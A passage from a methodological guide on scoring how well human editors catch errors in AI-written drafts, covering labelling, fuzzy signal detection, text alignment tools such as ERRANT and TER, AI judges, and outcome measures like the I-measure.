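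| False-alarm rate, planted labels only | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Hit rate, whole draft labelled | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| False-alarm rate, whole draft labelled | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

If only the planted errors are labeled as wrong, D looks like the better editor, because C's two extra corrections count as false alarms and D's two misses count as correct rejections.

Even carefully prepared material can contain unlabelled errors. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examined AI repairs that had fixed every planted bug but seemed to include unnecessary changes. In 1.9% of these repairs, the extra changes had fixed real bugs in the reference program. Those programs came from established collections that already had tests. An AI's first draft of a report hasn't been checked in this way, so it may well contain more unlabelled errors.

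A draft with planted errors may also contain natural ones, which the AI made itself, so the whole draft needs to be labeled. After planting the errors, the scorer saves the draft and has someone check every other unit against the sources before anyone looks at the edits. Reporting hit rates separately for planted and natural errors is useful because the labels for planted errors are more certain. The scorer could also correct the natural errors before planting new ones, but the draft would then be less like the ones editors normally receive.

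Labelling takes more work when each candidate gets a newly generated draft, as in the test by Peh and colleagues, because the model may make different mistakes each time. Someone has to label every saved draft without seeing the candidate's edits.

Checkers will still overlook some errors, and an edit may reveal one. The scorer can reconsider that unit if the decision rests on the source documents and the new label applies to everyone who edited the same draft. Peh and colleagues have a similar rule for doubtful marks. The marker refers the point to the person in charge of the test and doesn't count it against the candidate in the meantime, and the ruling then guides later marking. Reconsidering units this way can't replace a full check, because it corrects labels only where an editor happened to notice something.

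### Units that are neither right nor wrong

If the trial in the summary found no effect on deaths but slightly shorter hospital stays, the claim that it "found no effect" is half true. Tone and emphasis are even harder to judge, since the sources may not show whether a summary is too gloomy or gives a minor result too much space.

The simplest option is to exclude such units before scoring. This leaves clearer labels, but the score omits decisions for which an organisation may particularly want a human editor. At a minimum, the scorer should report how many units they excluded.

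Another option is to add a third label. The marking guide that Sarti and colleagues used has a "neutral" grade for wording that is acceptable but that the checker would have translated differently or wants to point out. A scorer can count edits to neutral units separately, so that they affect neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate. This works well for tone and emphasis, which are often matters of preference, but less well for half-truths, because a claim that could mislead readers would be treated as a matter of taste.

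The scorer can also give each unit a degree of wrongness between 0 and 1, for example by having checkers rate it or by counting their votes. Szalma and Hancock used ratings in seven categories spaced evenly from 0 to 1 (*A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, 2013). Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition to find false or unsupported spans in AI answers, used votes, giving each span a probability of being wrong based on how many annotators marked it (*HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025).

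Votes are easy to collect but can be misleading. If only one checker in five notices a wrong dose, the dose gets a wrongness score of 0.2, even though it is completely wrong. Ratings are safer for half-truths because checkers directly judge how wrong the claim is.

### Fuzzy signal detection

Ordinary signal detection can't score a unit as 0.6 wrong. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) extends it to cases like this. The paper's main example is air traffic control, where US rules define a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally. Controllers often act sooner, because aircraft 6 miles apart are less safe than aircraft 20 miles apart. The paper therefore gives each distance a value for how far it counts as a conflict, with 1 for a collision, 0.9 for 5 miles, 0.5 for 10 miles and almost 0 for 20.

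In editing, let *s* be how wrong a unit is and *r* how strongly the editor responds to it, both from 0 to 1. Each unit can then belong partly to several outcomes:

- Hit = the smaller of *s* and *r*
- Miss = *s* − *r*, or 0 if that is negative
- False alarm = *r* − *s*, or 0 if that is negative
- Correct rejection = the smaller of 1 − *s* and 1 − *r*

Suppose checkers rate "found no effect" at 0.6, and the editor makes a small change to "found no clear effect", which counts as a response of 0.3 on the scorer's scale. The hit is 0.3, the smaller of the two numbers, and the miss is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the editor dealt with half of the problem. The false alarm is 0 because the response did not exceed the rating. The correct rejection is 0.4, the smaller of 1 − 0.6 and 1 − 0.3. The four values always add up to 1.

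Other responses to the same claim give different results.

| Response to a unit with wrongness 0.6 | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 (small change) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 (matches the problem) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 (treated as entirely wrong) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

For a whole draft, the hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of the *s* values. The false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of the 1 − *s* values. If every *s* and *r* is 0 or 1, these formulas give the ordinary rates.

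The difficult part is choosing the scale for *r*. The formulas assume that a wrongness of 0.6 calls for a response of exactly 0.6, but the text of an edit doesn't show whether adding "clear" should count as 0.3 or 0.5. Parasuraman and colleagues advise that if the match between the scales is doubtful, the results are still useful for comparing people within one system but should be compared cautiously with results from another.

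A scorer could avoid the problem by recording only whether the editor changed the unit, but then no editor can get a perfect score on a half-truth. Changing the claim gives a false alarm of 0.4, and leaving it gives a miss of 0.6. Parasuraman and colleagues note that this can understate people's accuracy and disadvantage anyone who happens to get more ambiguous cases. Giving every editor the same draft removes that disadvantage. Parasuraman and colleagues also suggest asking people how confident they are, or rounding *s* to 0 or 1 and using the ordinary method.

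Later work supports calculating sensitivity from fuzzy rates. Szalma and Hancock found that the usual statistical assumptions held, and that the fuzzy method gave higher sensitivity than the ordinary one when cases were ambiguous. Fuzzy and ordinary scores therefore shouldn't appear in the same ranking. Szalma and O'Connell reached the same conclusion about the assumptions by simulation in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory: A Monte Carlo Investigation* (2011), but wrote that the theory of how people set a criterion in fuzzy cases needs more work.

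### How disagreement between labellers limits the score

Several labellers are better than one, but a majority vote can hide how much they disagreed. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), an earlier competition on detecting AI errors, had five annotators judge whether a reference text supported each AI output, and used the majority judgement as the label. The organisers' first and "perhaps most important" observation about the results was that the annotators disagreed about which outputs were hallucinations.

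Labelling errors lower even a perfect editor's score. Suppose a set of drafts has 1,000 units, 200 of them wrong, and the labels are 95% accurate for both wrong and correct units. The labellers mark 190 of the wrong units as wrong, along with 40 of the 800 correct ones. An editor who fixes every real error and changes nothing else gets 190 hits out of the 230 units marked wrong, a hit rate of 83%.

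Now suppose a better AI system makes only 40 errors in 1,000 units. The labellers, just as accurate as before, mark 38 of these as wrong, along with 48 correct units. The same perfect editor now has a hit rate of 38 out of 86, or 44%. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of how people judge machine translation, also warns that as translations improve, raters' own errors and biases can hide differences in quality. If editors seem to get worse when a new AI system arrives, the scorer should therefore check the labels first.

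The scorer can estimate the limit of what the labels can measure by scoring one labeller as if they were an editor. The scorer builds the labels from the other labellers' verdicts, then calculates the first labeller's hit rate and false-alarm rate against them. If a careful labeller with plenty of time gets a hit rate of only 70%, an editor who gets 72% may have reached that limit.

It also helps to score the same edits with stricter and looser labels. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), Mu-SHROOM used one set of spans marked by more than half of the annotators and another of spans marked by at least one. If two editors' ranking reverses between the two sets, the labels aren't good enough to show which editor is better.

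## Matching the draft to the final version

Once every unit has a label, the scorer has to find what happened to it in the final version. For a short draft with a few changed figures, reading the two versions side by side is enough. A study with hundreds of drafts needs software to match the units, a step researchers call alignment. The software has trouble when an editor moves a paragraph, joins two sentences or rewrites the draft from scratch.

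### Edit distance

Edit distance is a poor guide to how much an edit mattered, but calculating it also produces an alignment. Dahlmeier and Ng (2012), in *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, describe the standard method, which fills in a table one cell at a time. Let D(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* words of the draft and the first *j* words of the final version. Turning *i* words into nothing takes *i* deletions, so D(*i*, 0) = *i*. Building *j* words from nothing takes *j* insertions, so D(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers:

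- D(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, which deletes a draft word
- D(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, which inserts a new word
- D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 0 if the two words are the same, or + 1 if one replaces the other

Suppose the draft reads "The trial found no effect" and the editor changes it to "The trial found a small effect".

| | (start) | The | trial | found | a | small | effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
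| **The** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **trial** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **found** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **no** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **effect** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, which is 2. To recover the alignment, the program works back from that cell to the top left, following the choices that produced each number. Four of the five draft words are unchanged. The editor either replaced the fifth, "no", with "a" and inserted "small" after it, or inserted "a" and replaced "no" with "small". The distance is the same both ways, so if the units are words, the scorer needs a rule for breaking ties.

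### Matching lines and moved phrases

Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code, compares whole lines. *Git* (2024), a tutorial on the program, explains that it lines up the matching lines in two versions of a file and reports the rest as removed or added. The manual page for Git's *diff-algorithm-option* lists four ways of doing this, of which Myers is the default. Another, histogram, tries to match the rarest lines first. A line that occurs only once is a good anchor, whereas finding a blank line or a closing bracket in both versions proves little, because it may occur a hundred times in a file.

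The choice of diff algorithm affects the results a little. Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019), in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, measured the amount of changed code in 14 Java projects. Switching algorithms changed the measurement for 1.7% to 8.2% of commits (sets of changes that programmers save together), depending on the project. The researchers recommend the histogram algorithm for studying code changes.

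If an editor moves a sentence from the end of a draft to the beginning, edit distance and line matching both count a deletion and an insertion. Translation edit rate (TER) adds moves as a fourth kind of edit, and counts moving a phrase as one edit, however long the phrase is and however far it moves. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines TER as the smallest number of edits needed to turn a machine translation into a correct one, divided by the length of the correct one.

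In the translation edit rate (TER) paper's example, the machine's sentence begins "This week the Saudis denied" and the correct one begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week". The machine also left out the word "American" later in the sentence. TER counts one move, two substitutions and one insertion, or 4 edits for 13 words, which is 31%. Without moves, the minimum is six edits, which replace all five opening words, including "denied" with "week". A scorer who relied on that alignment would record "denied" as replaced, although the correct sentence still contains it.

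Finding the best set of moves takes too long, so TER repeatedly makes whichever move saves the most other edits until no move helps, then uses ordinary edit distance for what remains. It moves words only if they exactly match the words at their destination, so a phrase that the editor both moved and reworded may still look like a deletion and an insertion.

### Adding a reference version

Comparing the draft with the final version shows what the editor changed. To check those changes against the ones the draft needed, the scorer can add a third text, a reference version without the errors. One method is to list the changes from the draft to each of the other two versions and count those that appear on both lists. Researchers in grammar correction found that this count can be badly wrong because the same correction can be described in several ways.

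*The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a learner who wrote "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits". The annotator listed three corrections: "a doubt" to "doubt", "system" to "systems" and "has" to "have". A correction program removed the "a" and changed nothing else. An older scorer, which compared the texts word by word, recorded this change as deleting "a". The annotator had listed it as "a doubt" to "doubt", so the edits didn't match and the program scored zero despite making one of the three corrections.

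Dahlmeier and Ng designed the MaxMatch scorer to prevent this. It collects all the shortest routes through the edit-distance table and joins neighbouring steps into longer edits, each containing at most two unchanged words. Deleting "a" and keeping "doubt" can then also count as changing "a doubt" to "doubt". MaxMatch chooses the route that has the most edits in common with the reference. In the example, it correctly counts the program's only change as a good one, and as one of the three needed. When Dahlmeier and Ng rescored the entries in an earlier competition, MaxMatch counted 155 valid edits by one system, while the official scorer had counted 141.

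Always choosing the most favourable description also makes the editor look more accurate. Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017), in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction*, show that MaxMatch can merge two nearby bad changes into one. If an editor wrongly changes "is a cat" to "are a cats", MaxMatch counts one mistake instead of two. This undercounting would be a serious fault in a scorer meant to count false alarms.

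Their own tool, ERRANT, extracts the edits before comparing them with anything. It uses a version of edit distance that gives a lower penalty for matching words with the same root or part of speech, so "guide" lines up with "guided". A set of rules then decides which neighbouring changes belong together. ERRANT processes the reference in the same way as the corrected text, because otherwise "have eating" to "has eaten" might be one edit in one list and two in the other. ERRANT usually gave systems from a 2014 competition lower scores than MaxMatch did. The top system scored 33.39 out of 100 with ERRANT, compared with 37.33 with MaxMatch, and Bryant and colleagues concluded that MaxMatch had been overestimating performance.

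MaxMatch and ERRANT both produce lists of edits, so correct words that nobody touched do not appear in them. A false-alarm rate needs those words in its denominator. Felice and Briscoe (2015), in *Towards a standard evaluation method for grammatical error detection and correction*, solve this by aligning all three texts at once, word by word. Suppose the trial in the earlier example really enrolled 214 patients:

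| Draft | Final version | Reference | What the alignment shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 214 | 214 | Changed to match the reference |
| patients | patients | patients | Unchanged, and matches the reference |
| in | in | in | Unchanged, and matches the reference |
| 2019 | 2018 | 2019 | Changed away from the reference |

Each row contains what the scorer needs to assign an outcome, but the table now has three dimensions. Three 20-word sentences need about 8,000 cells, and three 1,000-word reports need about a billion, so the scorer has to match the sentences first and then align the words within them.

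Scores based on word-by-word alignment also depend on how many words a correction changes. *CLEME* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) discusses the faulty phrase "the technologies were". One annotator corrected it to "technologies have", which takes two edits, and another to "technology has", which takes three. Both corrections are good, but counting edits gives more credit for the second. CLEME merges overlapping edits into chunks and cuts the draft, the final version and every reference at the same places, so they all have the same number of chunks, some of which may be empty. The faulty phrase becomes one chunk with two acceptable corrections.

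To test whether these boundaries are stable, Ye and colleagues took 1,312 sentences that ten people had each corrected. They set the boundaries using nine of the corrections and checked where the tenth person's edits fell. 90.66% were inside chunks that the others had also changed, 7.74% were in chunks the others had left alone, and only 1.61% crossed a boundary. The corrections in this test were mostly small grammatical ones. If an editor rewrites a whole sentence, the overlapping edits can merge into one chunk that spans the sentence, and that single unit may contain several facts.

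*CLEME2.0* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that also separates a failed correction of a real error from a change where none was needed. Both differ from the reference, but an editor who makes the first kind of change has at least found the error.

All of these tools require the editor's wording to match a reference exactly. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) relax that requirement in *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation*. Their scorer, UOT-ERRANT, measures how each edit that ERRANT finds changes the meaning of the sentence. A language model turns the sentence with and without the edit into lists of numbers, and the difference between the lists represents the edit. The scorer then pairs edits that have similar effects, gives partial credit for partial matches and leaves some edits unpaired. Its improvement over older methods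 was largest for texts with many edits. Exact matching is safer for facts, since a language model may represent changing 412 to 214 and changing it to 241 very similarly.

### Matching claims by meaning

If the units are claims, the scorer can ignore the wording and check whether the final version states, contradicts or omits each claim on the draft's list. For example, the editor of the trial summary might submit "Researchers recruited 214 patients. The treatment made no difference."

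| Claim in the draft | Final version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 patients | "Researchers recruited 214 patients" | Contradicts |
| It enrolled them in 2019 | Nothing about the year | Omits |
| It found no effect | "The treatment made no difference" | States |

Word alignment would find almost no overlap between these sentences and the originals. But a verdict of "contradicts" shows only that the editor changed the claim. The verdict would be the same if the editor had written 241. The scorer therefore also checks whether the final version replaces each contradicted claim with the correct one from the reference.

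A person can answer these questions for a few drafts, but larger studies will probably use an AI model as the judge. Research on grammar correction offers some evidence on how well this might work. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) had three AI models judge whether each proposed correction resolved, partly resolved or missed each marked error in learners' sentences, and took the majority verdict. They used these verdicts, along with the models' preferences between corrections, to train an automatic scorer called SURE.

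They then compared SURE's preferences with those of human judges. When one correction came from a system that rewrites freely and the other from a traditional system, SURE matched the human preference 73.3% of the time and ERRANT only 39.8%. When both came from systems that rewrite freely, SURE's agreement fell to 58.1%. Judging by meaning is clearly fairer to rewrites but still makes many mistakes. The comparison tested preferences between whole sentences, so it gives no error rate for verdicts on single claims.

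Even a good judge can distort a false-alarm rate, because editors rarely spoil correct claims. Suppose the drafts contain 300 correct claims and the editor spoils 6 of them, a rate of 2%. The judge flags all 6 but also wrongly flags 4% of the other 294 as contradicted or missing, which adds about 12. The editor's false-alarm rate then appears to be 18 out of 300, or 6%, three times the true rate.

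Software can settle the easy cases first. If the sentence containing a claim is identical in both versions, the judge usually doesn't need to see it. The exception is a sentence that depends on one the editor changed, such as "It closed a year later" after a change to the starting year. Screening out unchanged sentences reduces the total number of mistakes, but editors who rewrite heavily are still affected by more of them than editors who make small corrections, because more of their claims go to the judge.

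Someone should check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand. A random sample will consist mostly of claims the editor left alone, so the checker should sample separately from "states", "contradicts" and "omits", and from light and heavy edits. Two people then read each sampled claim and the whole final version without seeing the judge's verdict. Even if they find no mistakes in 50 verdicts, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. To estimate the judge's overall error rate, the scorer weights each group's error rate by that group's share of all the verdicts.

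The kinds of mistakes the judge makes matter as well as the number. It may treat "reduced deaths" and "may have reduced deaths" as the same claim, or report a claim as missing because the editor moved it into a table. A judge that regularly confuses cautious claims with confident ones will miss the kind of changes a careful editor makes.

### Edits that are hard to match

Any tool that pairs sentences by position has trouble when an editor merges or splits them. According to *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* (2025), differences in how two texts divide into sentences can prevent ERRANT from producing a score. The paper describes a newer version that aligns the texts and resolves those differences before scoring. For AI drafts, the scorer can allow one draft sentence to match two in the final version, or the reverse. Matching claims instead of sentences avoids most of this difficulty,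 because each claim keeps its own entry on the list however the sentences are divided.

An editor can also fix an error by changing words other than the ones labelled wrong. Felice and Briscoe discuss a learner's sentence that begins "This machines is designed". One annotator changed "This" to "These" and "is" to "are", while another changed only "machines" to "machine". If the scorer has labelled "machines" as the wrong word, the first annotator seems to have ignored the error and changed two correct words. Felice and Briscoe record both solutions under the same error. A scorer can likewise record two solutions under one error when a total in a draft disagrees with the figures above it, because the editor may correct either the total or the figures, depending on which is wrong.

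In longer documents, a correction may be pages away from the error. An editor might leave "412 patients" in the summary but add a footnote saying that the true number is 214. Word alignment would show the wrong number as unchanged, while a judge who reads the whole document would see that the footnote contradicts it. Before marking starts, the scorer needs a rule for whether such corrections count. A footnote on the same page may be enough to correct the claim for most readers, but a correction in an appendix probably isn't.

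When an editor abandons a draft and starts again, an alignment program will still find matching words, but they don't show that the editor kept anything from the draft. Any two English texts on the same subject share many words, as the AI's drafts did with the security reports that analysts wrote from scratch. It is better to record the draft as abandoned and compare the two texts claim by claim. That shows which of the draft's claims are in the new text, though not whether the editor took them from the draft.

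### Final versions and edit logs

Everything so far uses only the draft and the final version, but some studies also record the editing in between. In the translation experiment by Sarti and colleagues, the editing program logged every keystroke and the times when a translator opened and left each segment of text. The translators whose corrections provided the labels worked in their own preferred programs without logging, so only their finished texts are available.

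Logs show changes that the editor later undid. Suppose an editor changes the correct 2019 to 2018, looks up the trial and changes it back. The final version is identical to one from an editor who never touched the year. The scorer should count both the same way in an outcome table, but only the log shows that one editor doubted the date. A log can also record that the editor cut a sentence from page 3 and pasted it on page 1, so the scorer doesn't have to infer the move from similar wording.

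Logs are much harder to interpret than finished texts. Rewording a sentence may take 80 keystrokes, including typing errors that the editor corrected at once, and someone has to decide which keystrokes belong to the same edit. An editor may open a segment without reading it, and a long pause may be careful checking or a phone call. Sarti and colleagues left out pauses of more than five minutes when they calculated editing speed.

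The program saves a snapshot of the text at intervals, and the scorer aligns each snapshot with the next. This is easier than aligning the first snapshot with the last, because less of the text changes between neighbouring ones. But the snapshots don't record anything the editor changed and then restored between saves.

### A worked example from code editing

The DECODE dataset, from Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, shows how the pieces fit together on real work. It follows what programmers did with code that an AI system had suggested and they had accepted. An add-on to their editing program saved the current file whenever they paused for one second. The researchers processed these files as follows:

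1. They started with 4,110 programmers and looked for saved files whose opening lines resembled the file in which the programmer had accepted the suggestion. They dropped any snapshot taken within 10 seconds of the previous one.
2. They ran Git's histogram comparison on each pair of neighbouring snapshots to trace the suggested lines through the file. This reduced 6.5 million lines of code to 772,200 that were directly relevant to the edits.
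3. They scored how similar each extracted piece of code was to the original suggestion and removed those below 0.68, on the assumption that the program had matched the wrong code. They kept pieces with a score of 0, which meant that the programmer had deleted the suggestion. Along with the removal of malformed data, this cut about 78,000 before-and-after pairs to 56,000.
4. They compared 125 pairs with edits that one of the researchers had extracted by hand. The program had detected 94.7% of the edits, and the code it extracted overlapped with the hand-extracted code by 88.1%.

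The finished dataset has 53,614 pairs from 1,141 programmers. For the hand check, Liang and colleagues chose the first and last snapshots of each suggestion because the code had the most time to change between them. They also included difficult cases such as long editing histories, so the results may understate how well the program does on ordinary pairs.

The similarity threshold is a bigger concern when scoring editors. A low similarity score can mean that the program matched the wrong code or that the programmer completely rewrote the right code. Liang and colleagues noticed that the threshold removed many edits but few whole editing histories, and they suggest that it cuts off a history once the code differs too much from the suggestion. That is reasonable for AI training data, but in a test of editors it would discard the most heavily edited work, so the scorer should check a sample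 of both rejected and accepted matches.

The programmers mostly kept a suggestion whole or deleted it whole. They abandoned 31% of suggestions within the first 15 minutes, and in 36% of cases they added less than 5% of the final code themselves. Line matching is easy when a suggestion survives whole, but meaningless when the programmer deletes it and writes something else. Any lines that still match may do so only because most programs contain them.

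A deletion doesn't show that the suggestion was wrong. An AI model sorted the edits by purpose, agreeing with human raters on 94% of a sample of 120 pairs, and 56% of the edited snapshots had changes to what the code does. Some of those changes may have fixed errors, while others may have added features the programmer had already planned. The dataset has no tests for the code, so the alignment can show which lines changed but not which were wrong.

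## Sorting each unit into an outcome

A unit's label shows whether it was right in the draft, and the alignment shows what the editor did to it. Together they determine most outcomes. But an editor can delete a wrong date, replace it with another wrong one, or add a sentence with a mistake in it, and these cases need separate rules.

### From label to outcome

The scorer can apply the same steps to every draft:

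1. If a unit was wrong and the final version has the right information in its place, score a hit. If the information is still wrong, score a miss, whether or not the editor changed it.
2. If the editor deleted a wrong unit, ask whether the reader needs the correct information. If not, the deletion solved the problem and is a hit. If so, the editor has replaced an error with a gap, which is a miss.
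3. If a unit was correct and still is, score a correct rejection. If the editor reworded it, also record an unneeded edit. If it is now wrong, score a false alarm.
4. If the editor deleted a correct unit that the reader needs, score a false alarm. If the reader loses nothing, score a correct rejection and record an unneeded edit.
5. Check any text in the final version that matches no unit in the draft, and count the errors in it separately.

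Here is how the steps apply to the trial summary, which says 412 patients where the true number is 214:

| In the draft | What the editor did | Outcome | Also record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Changed 412 to 214 | Hit | |
| Wrong | Left 412 | Miss | |
| Wrong | Changed 412 to 241 | Miss | Failed correction |
| Wrong | Cut the number of patients | Miss | Deletion |
| Wrong | Cut a mistaken aside about the hospital's history | Hit | Deletion |
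| Correct | Left 2019 | Correct rejection | |
| Correct | Changed "in 2019" to "during 2019" | Correct rejection | Unneeded edit |
| Correct | Changed 2019 to 2018 | False alarm | |
| Correct | Cut the finding of no effect | False alarm | Deletion |
| Correct | Cut a second mention of the year | Correct rejection | Unneeded edit |
| Not in the draft | Added that every patient was over 65, which is false | None | New error |

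Before seeing any edits, the scorer should decide what the reader needs, using the same list of required content as for omissions. A scorer who sees the edits first may excuse a deletion because the shorter text reads well.

The rule for deleting wrong units is strict because, if every such deletion counted as a hit, an editor could get a high hit rate by cutting anything doubtful. But a missing dose is usually less dangerous than a wrong one, so it is worth reporting how many of the misses are deletions. Felice and Briscoe's I-measure, a scoring method built on their three-way alignment, treats deletions in much the same way. Deleting a wrong word is a full success if the reference version also leaves it out, and a failed correction if the reference has another word there.

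New errors in added text don't count toward either rate, because no unit in the draft corresponds to them. Felice and Briscoe count an inserted word as a false positive (their term for a false alarm) if the reference has nothing at that point. That works for words, but an editor could add any number of false claims, so a list of claims offers no sensible denominator. The scorer can instead report the number of new errors per draft. Without that count, an editor who fixed every error and then added a false paragraph would get a perfect score.

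When AI models repair code, they can often fix the original errors but add new ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examined a sample of repairs that contained some good edits but still failed the program's tests. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed every planted bug but broken the program with new errors.

### Noticing an error and fixing it

An editor who changes an incorrect 412 to 241, which is also wrong, gets a miss, and so does an editor who leaves 412 in place. The editor who changed it probably noticed that something was wrong and may need better access to the sources, while the other probably didn't notice and may need to check more carefully.

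Researchers in grammar correction met this problem when they compared three versions of a sentence: the writer's original, an annotator's correction, and a program's correction. Chodorow, Dickinson and colleagues set out the possible combinations in *Problems in Evaluating Grammatical Error Detection Systems*. If all three versions differ, the program has found a real error but corrected it wrongly. They count this as a success when scoring detection. When scoring correction, they count it as both a false positive, because the program made a bad change, and a false negative (a miss), because the error remains.

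For editors, the scorer can divide the hit rate into two parts:

- Noticing rate = wrong units where the editor tried to deal with the error ÷ all wrong units
- Repair rate = hits ÷ wrong units where the editor tried to deal with the error

Suppose a draft has five wrong claims. An editor fixes three, replaces the fourth with another wrong claim and overlooks the fifth. The noticing rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and the repair rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Multiplying them gives the hit rate of 60%.

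In CLEME2.0, Ye and colleagues similarly divide the necessary corrections into those the program got right, those it got wrong and those it never attempted, so the three shares add up to 100%. In the example, they are 60%, 20% and 20%. A fourth score, for over-correction, is the share of the program's edits that changed text that the reference leaves unchanged. Its denominator is the number of edits, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

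An editor can change a wrong unit without noticing the error. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on Chinese professional writing with planted errors of language and fact. In one medical text, the diagnosis was a misspelling of "urethritis", although the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. Models often corrected the spelling and left the wrong diagnosis. A scorer who recorded only that the word had changed would wrongly conclude that the model had noticed the medical error. The scorer should therefore count an error as noticed only if the edit addresses what was wrong, and should list the spelling and the diagnosis as separate units.

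The same study scored detection and correction separately. The system with the best overall score, the AI model GLM-4.7 with a search tool, located 70.0% of the errors and corrected 68.9%, so nearly all the errors it failed to correct were ones it hadn't located. Human editors could easily show a larger gap between detection and correction, for example if they recognise a suspicious figure but can't find the true one.

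Some editors write a comment instead of changing the text. A comment such as "check this number" beside 412 shows that the editor noticed the error, but the claim is still wrong, so the unit counts as a miss unless the task allows editors to refer problems to someone else. The same comment beside a correct number leaves the text correct and should not count as a false alarm. Peh and colleagues apply a similar rule in their test of decisions at work. A candidate who cancels something that breaks no written rule commits a false alarm, and should instead refer the question to someone with the authority to settle it.

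### How the I-measure handles failed corrections

Felice and Briscoe keep the double counting for failed corrections but reduce its effect. They begin with weighted accuracy, which gives more weight to what an editor changes than to what the editor leaves alone. With their chosen weight of 2, and with failed corrections separated from the other misses, the formula is:

Weighted accuracy = (2 × hits + correct rejections) ÷ (2 × hits + correct rejections + 2 × false alarms + 1.5 × failed corrections + other misses)

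A false alarm counts twice as much as an error the editor leaves alone, and a failed correction counts 1.5 times as much. The I-measure then compares the editor's score with the score for the unchanged draft. If the editor did better, the I-measure is the gain divided by the largest possible gain. If the editor did worse, it is the editor's score divided by the unchanged draft's score, minus 1. The I-measure runs from −1 (everything wrong) to 1 (everything right), and 0 means the editing did not change the score.

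The formula was designed for words, but it also works for the 20-claim draft. The unchanged draft has a weighted accuracy of 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Editor A, with three hits and one false alarm, scores 20 out of 24, or 0.83, which gives an I-measure of 0.33. Editor B, with four hits and five false alarms, scores 18 out of 29, or 0.62, which gives an I-measure of −0.17. Both signs are correct because A improved the draft and B made it worse.

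Felice and Briscoe rescored 12 programs from a 2014 grammar competition, and only one scored better than leaving the text unchanged. That program made just 19 correct changes but very few bad ones, and it had ranked tenth under MaxMatch. The program with the most correct changes, 386, also had 641 false positives and came second to last in the rescoring.

Human readers might not agree with the ranking. In *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human judgments of the programs' output. Neither the I-measure's rankings nor MaxMatch's agreed well with the human ones. This may be because both methods compare the wording with a limited set of references, so they can penalise a good correction that no annotator wrote.

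Failed corrections should not count toward an editor's false-alarm rate. The rate's denominator includes only units that were correct before editing, and a failed correction starts with a wrong unit, so counting it would add a unit to the numerator that isn't in the denominator. Failed corrections should lower edit precision, though, because it measures the share of changes that fixed an error.

### Harmless changes to correct text

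Suppose Editor A also rewords four correct claims in the 20-claim draft without changing their meaning. Editor A has now changed five correct claims but has still made only one of them wrong.

Peh and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the share of true statements the candidate changed. Taken literally, this includes harmless rewording, so A's rate is 5 out of 15. If only harmful changes count, it is 1 out of 15. The I-measure would also count A's four harmless rewordings as false positives unless a reference contained the same wording.

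| | A, harmful changes only | A, every change | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| False-alarm rate | 1 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| I-measure | 0.33 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Wrong claims in the final version | 3 | 3 | 6 |

B's version has twice as many wrong claims as A's, but if every change counts, B looks like the better editor because the two have the same false-alarm rate and B has a higher hit rate. The I-measure also ranks B higher. Counting every change lowers A's sensitivity (d′), even though A is no worse at telling right claims from wrong ones.

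There are still good reasons to count every change. Rewording takes time, and someone may have to review it. It can also introduce errors, as when the participant smoothing a video description changed chili sauce to ketchup. Counting changes is easier than judging harm, so two markers are more likely to agree. The broad definition also suits Peh and colleagues' test, because a candidate who rewrites a true but surprising statement may well have doubted it.

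A change of style is not a sign of mistrust. An editor who changes "in the event that" to "if" has kept the AI's claim, may be following the organisation's style guide, and would probably reword a colleague's draft in the same way. Scoring that edit as under-reliance would wrongly imply that the editor had discarded or spoiled correct AI content.

The narrower definition is better for measuring reliance. Unneeded edits still need a separate rate, which is 4 out of 15 for A. Chodorow and colleagues recommend publishing the raw counts of all four outcomes so that readers can calculate other measures. If unneeded edits are included as a fifth count, readers who prefer the broad definition can add them back.

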